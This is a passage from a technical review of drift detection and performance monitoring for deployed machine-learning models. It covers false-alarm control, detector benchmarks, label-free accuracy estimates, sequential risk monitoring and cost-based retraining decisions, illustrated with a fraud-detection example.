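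These experiments compared two fixed samples once. Rabanser and colleagues left for later work the problem of repeating the comparison every day, as a deployed monitor does.

### False alarms from large samples and many tests

The KS threshold shrinks as samples grow. With a million cases in each sample, it is about 0.002, so a rise from 50% to 50.2% in the share of payments under €20 is enough to trigger an alarm. The change is real, but no fraud team would act on it. A sensible remedy is to raise an alarm only when the difference is statistically significant and D is above a minimum the team chose in advance, such as 0.05.

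Testing many features produces alarms even when nothing has changed. With 50 features and an independent 5% test on each, at least one will raise a false alarm on 92% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at the 0.1% level. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% a day, however the features are related. In the MNIST example, Rabanser and colleagues divided by the 784 pixels and still found that the sixes differed.

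The daily correction doesn't account for repeated testing over time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 78%. To keep that chance below 5% for the whole month, the team has to divide the 5% significance level by 1,500 (50 features times 30 days). With 1,000 cases per sample, the KS threshold rises from 0.061 without correction to 0.087 with the daily correction and 0.105 with the monthly one. Large shifts will still exceed the monthly threshold, but a shift of 0.08 will usually go undetected.

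The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni when several features change together, as they do after a pipeline fault. It sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.1%. It then flags the feature with that p-value and every feature with a smaller one. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flagged features will be false alarms on average. When no feature has changed, the procedure raises false alarms on about as many days as Bonferroni does.

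Other tests allow continuous monitoring from the start. An anytime-valid test works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new case that the data have changed. If the data haven't changed, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. In the comparisons in *What Changed?* (2026), which were mostly simulated, a test of this type raised no false alarms, but its detection delay was 20% longer.

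These corrections don't help if the cases in a sample are related or the reference is unsuitable. A thousand payments by 200 regular customers carry less information than a thousand by different people, so the usual threshold is too low for such a sample. Sunday's payments should be compared with those from other Sundays.

### Recent comparisons of detectors

Singh measured false alarms in a simulated month of monitoring, using census records from the Adult Income dataset. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of alarm days out of 30.

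| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 cases | 150 cases | 200 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The PSI result is believable because small samples inflate the index. With B bins, n recent cases, m reference cases and no drift, the average PSI is roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). For ten bins, 50 recent cases and a large reference set, that is 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. With 100 recent cases it is only 0.09, so something else must have contributed to the 29 alarm days, probably rare values that left some bins nearly empty. A threshold of 0.2 is unsafe for small batches. A team can find a better one by calculating the PSI on random batches of its reference data.

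The KS and MMD figures are harder to accept. A single test at the 5% level, run once a day, should give false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30, and separate tests on 14 features should give them on about 15. Singh reports fewer than one. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with a substantial reduction in false alarms, but the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical. These rows probably don't show what a team would get from testing every feature at the 5% level.

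Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, ran a larger test with seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather records and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced a change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times. After a sudden change, a detector had 500 to 2,500 cases, depending on the dataset, to raise a correct alarm. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts found; 1 is perfect.

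| Detector | Input | Features reordered | High values of one feature removed | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | features | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STUDD | how well a second model imitates the first | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| SEED | errors, with labels | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | errors, with labels | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

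ABCD(X) was nearly perfect at detecting swapped features, which a software fault could cause by mixing up the columns. It scored zero on relabelled classes, which was unavoidable because the inputs stayed the same. The other two failures were avoidable. Removing every value above a feature's median gives a KS distance of about 0.5 on that feature, which a simple test would detect with 100 cases, and making one class rarer usually changes the inputs too. A detector that monitors all the features at once can evidently miss a large change in one of them, so it makes sense to test each feature separately as well.

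Cerqueira and colleagues are not entirely independent, because their team includes inventors of ABCD, STUDD and ADWIN. However, other researchers developed SEED and STEPD, the two best all-round detectors. Prati and de Faria's replays of records in their original order also suggest that shuffling made the task easier than real monitoring.

A monitor that detects nearly every drift can still be useless if most of its alarms are false. GMA, an error-based detector in this benchmark, found 97% to 100% of the drifts in every setting, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

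Lukats and colleagues ran seven input-only detectors on 11 real streams, leaving the data in their original order. Only one stream had known drift dates, so for the rest they had to judge a detector by how well a classifier performed when the detector's alarms controlled retraining. This measure tends to favour frequent alarms, whether or not anything has changed. They recommend three detectors, depending on the measure: the Discriminative Drift Detector (a domain classifier), the Image-Based Drift Detector and Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood. They had rejected 15 of the 61 papers they found because the descriptions were too incomplete to program the method reliably.

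False alarm rates and detection delays also depend on the model being monitored. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) showed this on a simulated stream with gradual drift in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, which tested ten detectors, all error-based. When DDM monitored a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model, it raised a false alarm about every 238,000 cases and took about 2,700 cases to detect a drift. With a decision tree, it raised a false alarm about every 1,400 cases and took about 700 to detect a drift. Tests on a model's outputs are likely to vary in the same way. A team therefore needs to measure false alarms and delays on its own model, because a vendor's figures from another model may be far off.

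### What practitioners monitor

The review by Naveed and colleagues covers 136 works on monitoring, including 36 blogs, white papers and other informal sources. Data drift (a change in the inputs) accounts for 26% of the things monitored in the informal sources and 18% in the academic papers. Informal sources also more often cite a shortage of labels as a reason for monitoring, at 8% against 3%. Naveed and colleagues suggest that academic authors often assume labels are available.

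Simple tests are the most common. The KS test appears in 19 of the 136 works, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a close relative of the PSI) in 12, the PSI in 9, and MMD in only one. These counts show what people write about, which may differ from what teams run. Only one of the works aims to prevent alert fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alarms because so many are false.

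## Estimating whether a shift harms the model

Tests on inputs can show that payments have changed, but an operator also needs to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. No method can answer that in every case without labels or an assumption about the correct outputs. Take a model f that outputs 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine, and two possible worlds with the same stream of payments x:

- World A: the correct output for every x is f(x), so the error rate is 0%.
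- World B: the correct output for every x is 1 − f(x), so the error rate is 100%.

A monitor without labels receives the same payments, scores and predictions in both worlds, so it raises an alarm equally often in both. If it raises a false alarm in at most 5% of runs in world A, it detects the failure in at most 5% of runs in world B, however many unlabelled payments it collects.

The argument also applies to a single kind of payment, even after the inputs have visibly changed. Toy-shop payments might surge in December, with the model approving them all, because parents are shopping or because thieves are using stolen cards. Only the second surge is harmful, but an input test raises the same alarm for both if the payments look the same.

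### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the payments given a fraud probability of 0.30 are fraudulent. CBPE then uses the probabilities to estimate how often the model is right. In this invented example, the model flags any payment with a probability of at least 0.5.

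| Fraud probability | Decision | Chance that the decision is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | flag | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | flag | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | pass | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | pass | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | pass | 0.95 |

The last column adds up to 4.25, so the expected accuracy is 4.25/5, or 85%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas that NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, uses to estimate each type of error in the same way. The expected number of frauds caught is the sum of the fraud probabilities for the flagged payments, which is 1.7. The expected number missed is the sum for the passed payments, which is 0.45. Estimated recall is 1.7/2.15, or 79%.

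Zafar and colleagues note that CBPE needs a large sample as well as calibrated probabilities. The actual accuracy on these five payments would typically differ from the 85% estimate by about 15 percentage points, compared with half a point for 5,000 payments in the same proportions.

The method fails under concept drift. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate the payments that the model scores at 0.10 and 0.05, until half of the payments with those scores are fraudulent. The scores stay the same, so the accuracy estimate stays at 85%. The true expected accuracy is now (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.50)/5, or 68%, and recall is about 57%.

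Covariate shift can also make CBPE's estimate wrong, although CBPE often handles it well. If more payments have scores near 0.5, the estimate correctly falls. But a score is calibrated only on average across the payments that share it. A score of 0.30 might cover two equally common kinds of payment, one with a fraud rate of 10% and the other with 50%. If the riskier kind becomes three times as common as the safer one, 40% of payments with that score will be fraudulent, even though the fraud rate within each kind hasn't changed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes the estimate as valid "within calibration, not through drift".

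*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two related methods that also need only the model's outputs after deployment. Difference of Confidence (DoC) assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If accuracy was 90% on the reference data and average confidence has since dropped from 95% to 91%, DoC estimates that accuracy is now 86%. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) counts every prediction above a confidence threshold as right and the rest as wrong. The team sets the threshold on labelled reference data so that the share of predictions counted as right matches the known accuracy.

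These adjustments help, but the remaining errors can be large. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested how well such methods estimate class-level measures, such as recall and precision, on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Estimates from raw confidence were off by 40 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates all the probabilities with a single number, reduced the error to 22 points, and ATC reduced it to 17. ATC with a separate threshold for each class reduced it to 8.5 points, which is still too large for an operator who wants to detect a five-point drop.

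### D3M and disagreement between models

Another approach relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this into a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The team trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. The average of that range gives the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from it stand in for alternative models.
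2. **Calibrate.** The team draws a batch of held-out cases from the original data and measures how often each alternative disagrees with the deployed model. It records the highest disagreement rate, then repeats the process with many batches.
3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the highest disagreement rate on a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if this rate is as high as the top 10% of the recorded rates, or whatever share the team has chosen.

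For instance, if 90% of the calibration batches had a highest disagreement rate below 12%, a new batch with a rate of 18% would trigger an alarm. The monitor needs no labels after deployment and no access to the training data, which helps when privacy rules restrict the storage of patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two classes and no concept drift. The guarantees depend on how often alternative models that fit the training data well disagree with the deployed model. If none of them disagrees more often on the new cases than on the old, the false alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level, and the excess shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest disagreement rate rises, the idealised monitor will probably detect it, given enough new cases. The monitor can fail if the deployed model is poorly trained,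 because some alternative may already have disagreed with it so often on the old data that the new disagreement doesn't stand out, and more cases won't solve this.

These guarantees concern disagreement, and their connection to accuracy is weaker. If accuracy falls without concept drift, and the chosen family of models includes the true labelling rule, then at least that alternative must disagree with the deployed model more than before. The proof of the converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition can therefore never hold once the data have drifted,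 and the proof doesn't establish the converse. For example, if a fraud model's training data include hardly any toy-shop payments, the alternatives may disagree about them in December even if the deployed model is right.

The evidence for D3M is therefore mainly experimental. The table shows how often four methods detected harmful shifts using small batches, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. The datasets were heart disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10) and Camelyon17 (microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals). Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during monitoring. The last row gives results for the test on model outputs that Lipton and colleagues proposed.

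| Method | Heart disease, 10 cases | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Output test | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron overall and needed less computation and data to run, but its results were less stable. On 50 heart disease cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say that D3M needs careful tuning. Setting the sampling temperature too high, for example, can produce perfect detection but constant false alarms.

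All three shifts in the table were harmful, so these results can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods afterwards. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance dropped clearly, and every method raised alarms. The result on harmless drift is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one prediction task.

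### Sequential risk monitoring

A team with some labels can measure harm directly instead of inferring it. But false alarms accumulate when the team tests the error rate every day, as they do with daily tests on inputs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks.

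The monitor tracks risk, the model's average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The team starts with labelled reference data and calculates U, an upper bound on the model's risk under the original conditions. As labels arrive after deployment, the software updates Lₜ, a lower bound on the average risk since launch. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + τ

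where τ is the rise in risk that the team will tolerate. The team chooses a small probability that U is wrong and another that Lₜ is ever wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most their sum.

The guarantee depends on Lₜ being time-uniform, meaning that it holds at all times simultaneously with the stated probability. An ordinary confidence bound has that probability only for a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data with a known mean and recalculated an ordinary bound with a 10% error allowance as each new value arrived. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. With their time-uniform bound, which is based on the betting idea behind anytime-valid tests, the share stayed within 10%.

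Checking after every labelled case requires a wider margin than checking once. A simple formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for a single check at 500 labelled cases, if the team accepts a 2.5% chance of error. A crude correction for checking after every case widens it to about 13 points. In the comparisons by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the betting bound was tighter than such corrections, so it needed fewer cases to detect the same harm.

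Uncertainty about the reference data can also let harmful drift go undetected. In one simulation, 1,000 reference cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. Suppose a fraud model with the same margin made errors on 10% of its reference cases, and the team tolerates a rise of 5 points. The alarm threshold is then 10 + 2.5 + 5 = 17.5%. If the true error rate rises to 16%, it exceeds the team's limit of 15%, but the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. More labelled reference cases would reduce the margin.

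Because the monitor uses the average since launch, it also reacts slowly after a long stable period, as DDM does. If the fraud model makes errors on 10% of its first 10,000 labelled cases and then on 30%, the average reaches 17.5% only after another 6,000 cases. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then applies to the average time to a false alarm, and if each test has a 5% false alarm limit, that time is guaranteed to be only 20 cases or more. A guarantee of 10,000 cases requires a limit of 0.01% per test, which makes each test slower. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another change detection method, with an expected delay that shrinks as the rise in risk grows.

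In experiments on altered images, the original monitor separated harmful from harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. They show three kinds of alteration: motion blur, a zigzag line drawn across the digit, and moving the digit within the image. Only moving the digit consistently triggered an alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three. They observed no decline in performance on clean digits.

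They also monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each photograph, designed to include the correct one about 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. To simulate gradual drift, they raised one class from 25% to 85% of cases in steps of 10 points, and the monitor consistently detected the harm.

The method makes few assumptions about how the data drift, but it requires independent cases, a loss with a fixed maximum, and labelled cases that represent the ones whose risk the team wants to know. Labels can arrive late, though this delays the alarm. The guarantee would not hold if labels came only from investigated alerts, and clustered errors, as in Prati and de Faria's replays, may raise the false alarm rate above the stated limit.

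### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

Labels are often the scarcest part of such a system. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended sequential risk monitoring to use unlabelled cases as well. Their method, PPRM, predicts the missing labels with a second model, then uses a technique called prediction-powered inference to correct the resulting bias with a small sample of true labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied the same idea to evaluating models, using a classifier's own confidence instead of a second model.

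At each step, PPRM estimates the risk as

R̂ = η × Ũ + (L − η × L̃)

- Ũ is the deployed model's average loss on the unlabelled cases, judged against the predicted labels.
- L is its average loss on the labelled cases, judged against the true labels.
- L̃ is its average loss on the same labelled cases, judged against the predicted labels.
- η sets how much weight the predicted labels get.

Suppose a fraud team has 1,000 unlabelled payments and 50 randomly chosen payments with true labels. The fraud model's predictions differ from the second model's labels on 12% of the unlabelled payments and 14% of the labelled ones. They differ from the true labels on 20% of the labelled payments. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%.

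This estimate is unbiased even if the predicted labels are badly wrong. The labelled and unlabelled payments come from the same distribution, so Ũ and L̃ have the same expected value and cancel on average, leaving the true risk. Good predictions make the estimate more precise. From the 50 true labels alone, the standard error would be about 5.7 percentage points. If the second model's labels missed three of the fraud model's ten mistakes on those payments and were otherwise correct, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 3.5 points.

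Poor predictions could make the estimate noisier than one based on the true labels alone, so PPRM adjusts η. At η = 0, it ignores the second model. The best value of η depends on how closely the losses calculated from predicted labels follow the true losses. PPRM estimates this value from earlier steps only, because using the current labels to choose η could bias the estimate and undermine the false alarm guarantee.

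PPRM averages the estimates over time and applies the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. Zhang and colleagues describe the false alarm guarantee as "assumption-free" because it holds regardless of the second model's quality. The guarantee still requires independent cases, a bounded loss and random selection of the cases to label.

In the main experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The image test added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the true average risk crossed the tolerance at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. PPRM also worked without a second model, using the deployed model's own predictions to supply the missing labels. It then raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for the labels-only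 version.

The language-model test monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from several public benchmarks. From step 200, Zhang and colleagues gave it harder questions, and its average risk crossed the tolerance at step 280. The labels-only monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. With PPRM, the average alarm time depended on which language model predicted the missing labels:

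| Model that predicted the labels | Alarm time, η fixed at 1 | Alarm time, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

PPRM shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170 with the best labelling model, saving about 80 human labels. It saved almost none with the weakest model and a fixed η. The harder questions were those Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly, so other Qwen models may have been at a disadvantage when labelling them.

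These delays also depend on a generous limit on false alarms. The default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor, and a stricter limit would make every method slower. In a separate test with a 15% target, Zhang and colleagues found that the false alarm rate stayed below the target throughout.

### Counterfactual model testing

An alarm about rising risk doesn't show what to repair. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the current faults on old data whose correct labels are known, and estimate how much performance each possible repair would recover.

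Leest and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening activity drops, customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or a failed join, an error in combining two data tables, may have replaced some customers' activity with zeros while their habits stayed the same. The inputs can look identical in both cases. Leest and colleagues call the first a population change and the second a change in materialization, meaning the way the pipeline produces the recorded features.

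Existing estimators tend to assume either a population change or a pipeline fault. Importance weighting, which suits a population change, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport, which suits a pipeline fault, matches old cases to new ones and carries their labels across. When Leest and colleagues simulated a shift toward less active customers, importance weighting misestimated the model's F1 score by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. When they simulated a failed join, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.09. With both changes at once, assuming no change gave the smallest error, 0.06, compared with 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport.

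Counterfactual model testing treats the two causes separately. The team first uses pipeline records, such as the share of joins that failed or the age of the activity data, to identify each fault. It then introduces the same faults into the labelled reference data and reweights those cases to match the current population, using only features that the faults haven't affected. Finally, it estimates current performance by running the model on the altered data and comparing the outputs with the known labels.

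To estimate the value of a repair, the team runs the test again with one fault removed:

repair gain = performance with this fault repaired − performance with all current faults

Both runs keep the current population and the other faults. In an invented fraud case, the merchant's country is missing from 60% of payments and the "time since last payment" input is several hours out of date. With both faults reproduced, the model catches 70% of frauds. If restoring the countries raises this to 71% and restoring the payment times raises it to 82%, the team should repair the payment times first, even though the missing countries probably triggered the larger data-quality alarm. A stale payment time was also the hidden cause of the missed bursts in the earlier example of a recurring failure.

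Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 real datasets, including loan defaults and taxi trips, to which they added missing values, out-of-date features and inconsistent conversions. In the cancellation data with missing values, reproducing both causes gave an average error of 6.8 points in estimated F1, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. Reproducing both causes was best in most comparisons, but for loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate.

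The repair estimates were more accurate. For the same cancellation data, the estimated gain was off by 1.6 F1 points on average, compared with 2.4 points without the population adjustment and 3.3 points for a guess of zero gain. The population adjustment reduced the average error in every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure.

A 12-week simulation with five faults showed how a team could use these estimates. Labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the join with customer profiles failed for a substantial share of cases, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a faulty list of payment types offered the largest gain. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the best repair. The method identified this repair but underestimated its benefit, and without the population adjustment it predicted a slight loss. By week 12, replacing outdated activity data would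 have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more cancellations.

In week 8 of the same simulation, the method missed a sharp fall in performance as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. The method assumes that the features used for reweighting capture the relevant population change, and that the relationship between those features and everything else, including the correct outputs, stays the same. If customers with the same recorded characteristics become more likely to cancel, an estimate based on the old labels will be wrong.

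The team must also know which faults have occurred and have enough records to reproduce them. When Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and hid some of them from the method, its estimates improved as they revealed more of the faults. They did not test what happens when a team identifies the wrong fault, and they simulated every fault, so the accuracy of these repair estimates in a working company remains unknown.

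## Deciding when an alarm should lead to an update

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and retraining is only one possible response. Suppose the fraud team's monitor flags that payment amounts no longer resemble the reference data. The cause could be a broken data feed, a fault in the software around the model, or a change in shopping habits, which may or may not be harmful. Retraining fixes only some of these problems, and it costs money even when it works.

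### Diagnosing the alarm

The easiest check is to compare a few dozen recent payments in the payment system's own records with the values that reached the model. If the amounts differ by a factor of 100, an engineer should fix the conversion and keep the corrupted days out of future training sets. Retraining makes sense after a feed problem only if the change is permanent. If a supplier stops providing the cardholder's country, for example, the team needs a model that works without it.

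The engineer can then run a stored set of old payments through the live system. The same inputs and weights should give the same scores as on release day, so a difference suggests a software fault, such as the wrong model version or an altered threshold. Retraining may not help in that case, because the new model would run on the same faulty software.

If both checks pass, the payments themselves have probably changed, and the team must find out whether the model now makes more mistakes. The team can label a random sample of recent payments or, if labels take too long to get, use one of the estimates from the previous section. It should also check important groups separately, as *TRIAGE* (2026) recommends for clinical models. If mistakes have not increased overall or in any of these groups, the team can leave the model alone and replace the reference data so that the alarm stops.

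Even a harmful shift may not justify retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a firm that predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, the model becomes wrong about apartments, but retraining it would hardly improve the answers customers receive.

In another of their examples, customers start to ask about cases near the model's decision boundary, where it has always made more mistakes. The error rate rises, but retraining would not help, because the labelled data have not changed and would produce the same model. The team would have to collect new kinds of information or pass the difficult cases to people.

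### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to update on a schedule. This needs no detector, but it wastes money when little is changing and can leave a bad model running for weeks after a sudden change. Updating on every drift alarm is faster, but it also leads to updates after harmless shifts and false alarms. Updating only when measured performance drops avoids most updates for harmless shifts, but the drop can't be measured until labels arrive. None of these rules includes a check that the improvement is worth what the update costs.

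The remaining option is to update when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over T periods as

total cost = c × (number of retrainings) + e × N × (sum of the error rates over the T periods)

where c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. The ratio α = c/(eN) expresses the price of retraining as an amount of error. The cost c includes computing, expert time, data cleaning and the risk of deploying a new model.

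Suppose the fraud model handles 50,000 payments a week, an error costs €2 on average and retraining costs €20,000. Then eN is €100,000 and α is 0.2, so retraining pays for itself once the weekly reductions in error rate add up to 20 percentage points. A reduction of one point for 20 weeks would be enough, as would two points for ten weeks.

Suppose an alarm reflects a harmful shift that has raised the error rate from 3% to 5%, and the team expects a new model to bring it down to 3.5%. Retraining would recover only 1.5 of the two points lost, which is worth €1,500 a week. If the shift lasts 26 weeks, retraining now gains €39,000, or €19,000 after €20,000 in costs. If the shift is a seasonal surge that ends after four weeks, retraining gains €6,000 and loses €14,000 after costs.

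If the team thinks there is a 60% chance of the longer shift, the expected net benefit of retraining now is 0.6 × €19,000 − 0.4 × €14,000 = €5,800. Retraining now is therefore worthwhile, but waiting four weeks is better because the team will then know whether the surge has ended. If it has not, the team can still retrain with 22 weeks left, for a net gain of €13,000. The expected net benefit of waiting is 0.6 × €13,000 = €7,800.

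The same figures can set a schedule for updates. Suppose the error rate rises steadily by 0.1 points each week after training, with no sudden change.

| Retrain every | Average weekly cost of extra errors | Average weekly cost of retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| week | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 4 weeks | €150 | €5,000 | €5,150 |
| 20 weeks | €950 | €1,000 | €1,950 |
| 52 weeks | €2,550 | €385 | €2,935 |

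If the error rate rises by g each week, the cheapest retraining interval is √(2α/g), which is 20 weeks here. Regol and colleagues also prove that the number of worthwhile retrainings is at most T − √(α/L), where L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained in successive periods and tested on the same data. With L at 0.1 points, this limit rules out retraining if the model will be in use for 15 weeks or less. The limit is loose, since in this example even a single retraining is worthwhile only if the model stays in use for at least 28 weeks.

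An average cost per error can also understate the most expensive failures. If the model misses 100 bursts of stolen-card purchases a week and each costs €300, the weekly loss is €30,000. Those misses add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, and an average of €2 per error would put their cost at only €200. A team that wants to stop a particular failure from recurring has to estimate the cost of that failure separately.

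The future error rates aren't known in practice, so Regol and colleagues forecast them with simple regressions fitted to the performance of perhaps 10 to 20 earlier models. They account for the uncertainty of the forecasts when deciding whether to retrain. Their method beat the alternatives on five real and two synthetic datasets. Drift detectors did well when retraining was cheap but triggered it "far too often" when it was expensive.

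Mahadevan and Mathioudakis use an old model's recent errors to estimate the cost of keeping it, giving more weight to errors on cases that resemble current customer queries. On real datasets, their method was more accurate than standard drift detectors and retrained less often. Regol and colleagues, who propose a different method, object that it assumes an almost unchanging data distribution. Both methods require the operator to assign a cost to each error, which may be harder than the forecasting.

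### What the 91% figure measures

The best schedule depends on how fast a model gets worse. Articles on drift often say that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time. This figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which paired four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it after a random gap. They then divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

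The paper gives no numerical threshold for when a rise in this ratio counts as degradation. It treats a ratio below 2 as "accurate" in a separate analysis, but doesn't connect that limit to the 91%. The patterns it describes include a slow rise in error, a sudden jump after a long good period, and a growing spread of errors around a steady average. The 91% is therefore the share of pairs that showed some form of degradation, which could be anything from slight to severe.

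The 32 datasets also covered only four subjects: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics and two weather series from one city. All the models predicted quantities, so none was a classifier like the fraud model. But Vela and colleagues left out datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, which probably made the decay look milder than it would be elsewhere.

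They conclude that data drift alone can neither explain model failures nor serve as a trigger for retraining. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that visible drift is a poor guide to whether a model will lose accuracy. On one dataset, a neural network started to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate, so the same drift can harm one model but not another. But the average error of a fixed model cannot change unless the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs does.

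Some of the errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even in airport and clinic data with no obvious seasonal pattern. A model whose error has risen after six months may therefore improve by twelve months without an update. In one weather example, training on a full year instead of three months reduced the peaks in error, so a team that retrains on a short recent window may be causing some of its recurring failures.

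Later studies support the general direction but not the percentage. *Dyport* (2024) used data up to 2015 to train several models that suggest biomedical hypotheses, then tested them on each year from 2016 to 2022. All of them gradually got worse, but the hospital model that Nguyen and colleagues monitored with D3M barely declined. A team has to measure the decay of its own model, which it can do by training on old data and testing on the data that came next.

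### Drift alarms against a schedule

In *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested whether drift alarms save money compared with regular retraining. They used three models that predict failures in computer systems. One predicted disk failures from a year of records from the storage company Backblaze. The other two predicted failed computing jobs, using 29 days of Google data and two months of Alibaba data.

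Periodic retraining updated the models every month, day and week respectively. The alternative was to retrain only when a KS test found a difference between the training data and the new batch. Batches without an alarm stayed out of the training set, so nobody had to label them. One version of the test used all the features, another used only those that mattered most to the model, and a third used principal component analysis (PCA) to condense the features into a few combinations.

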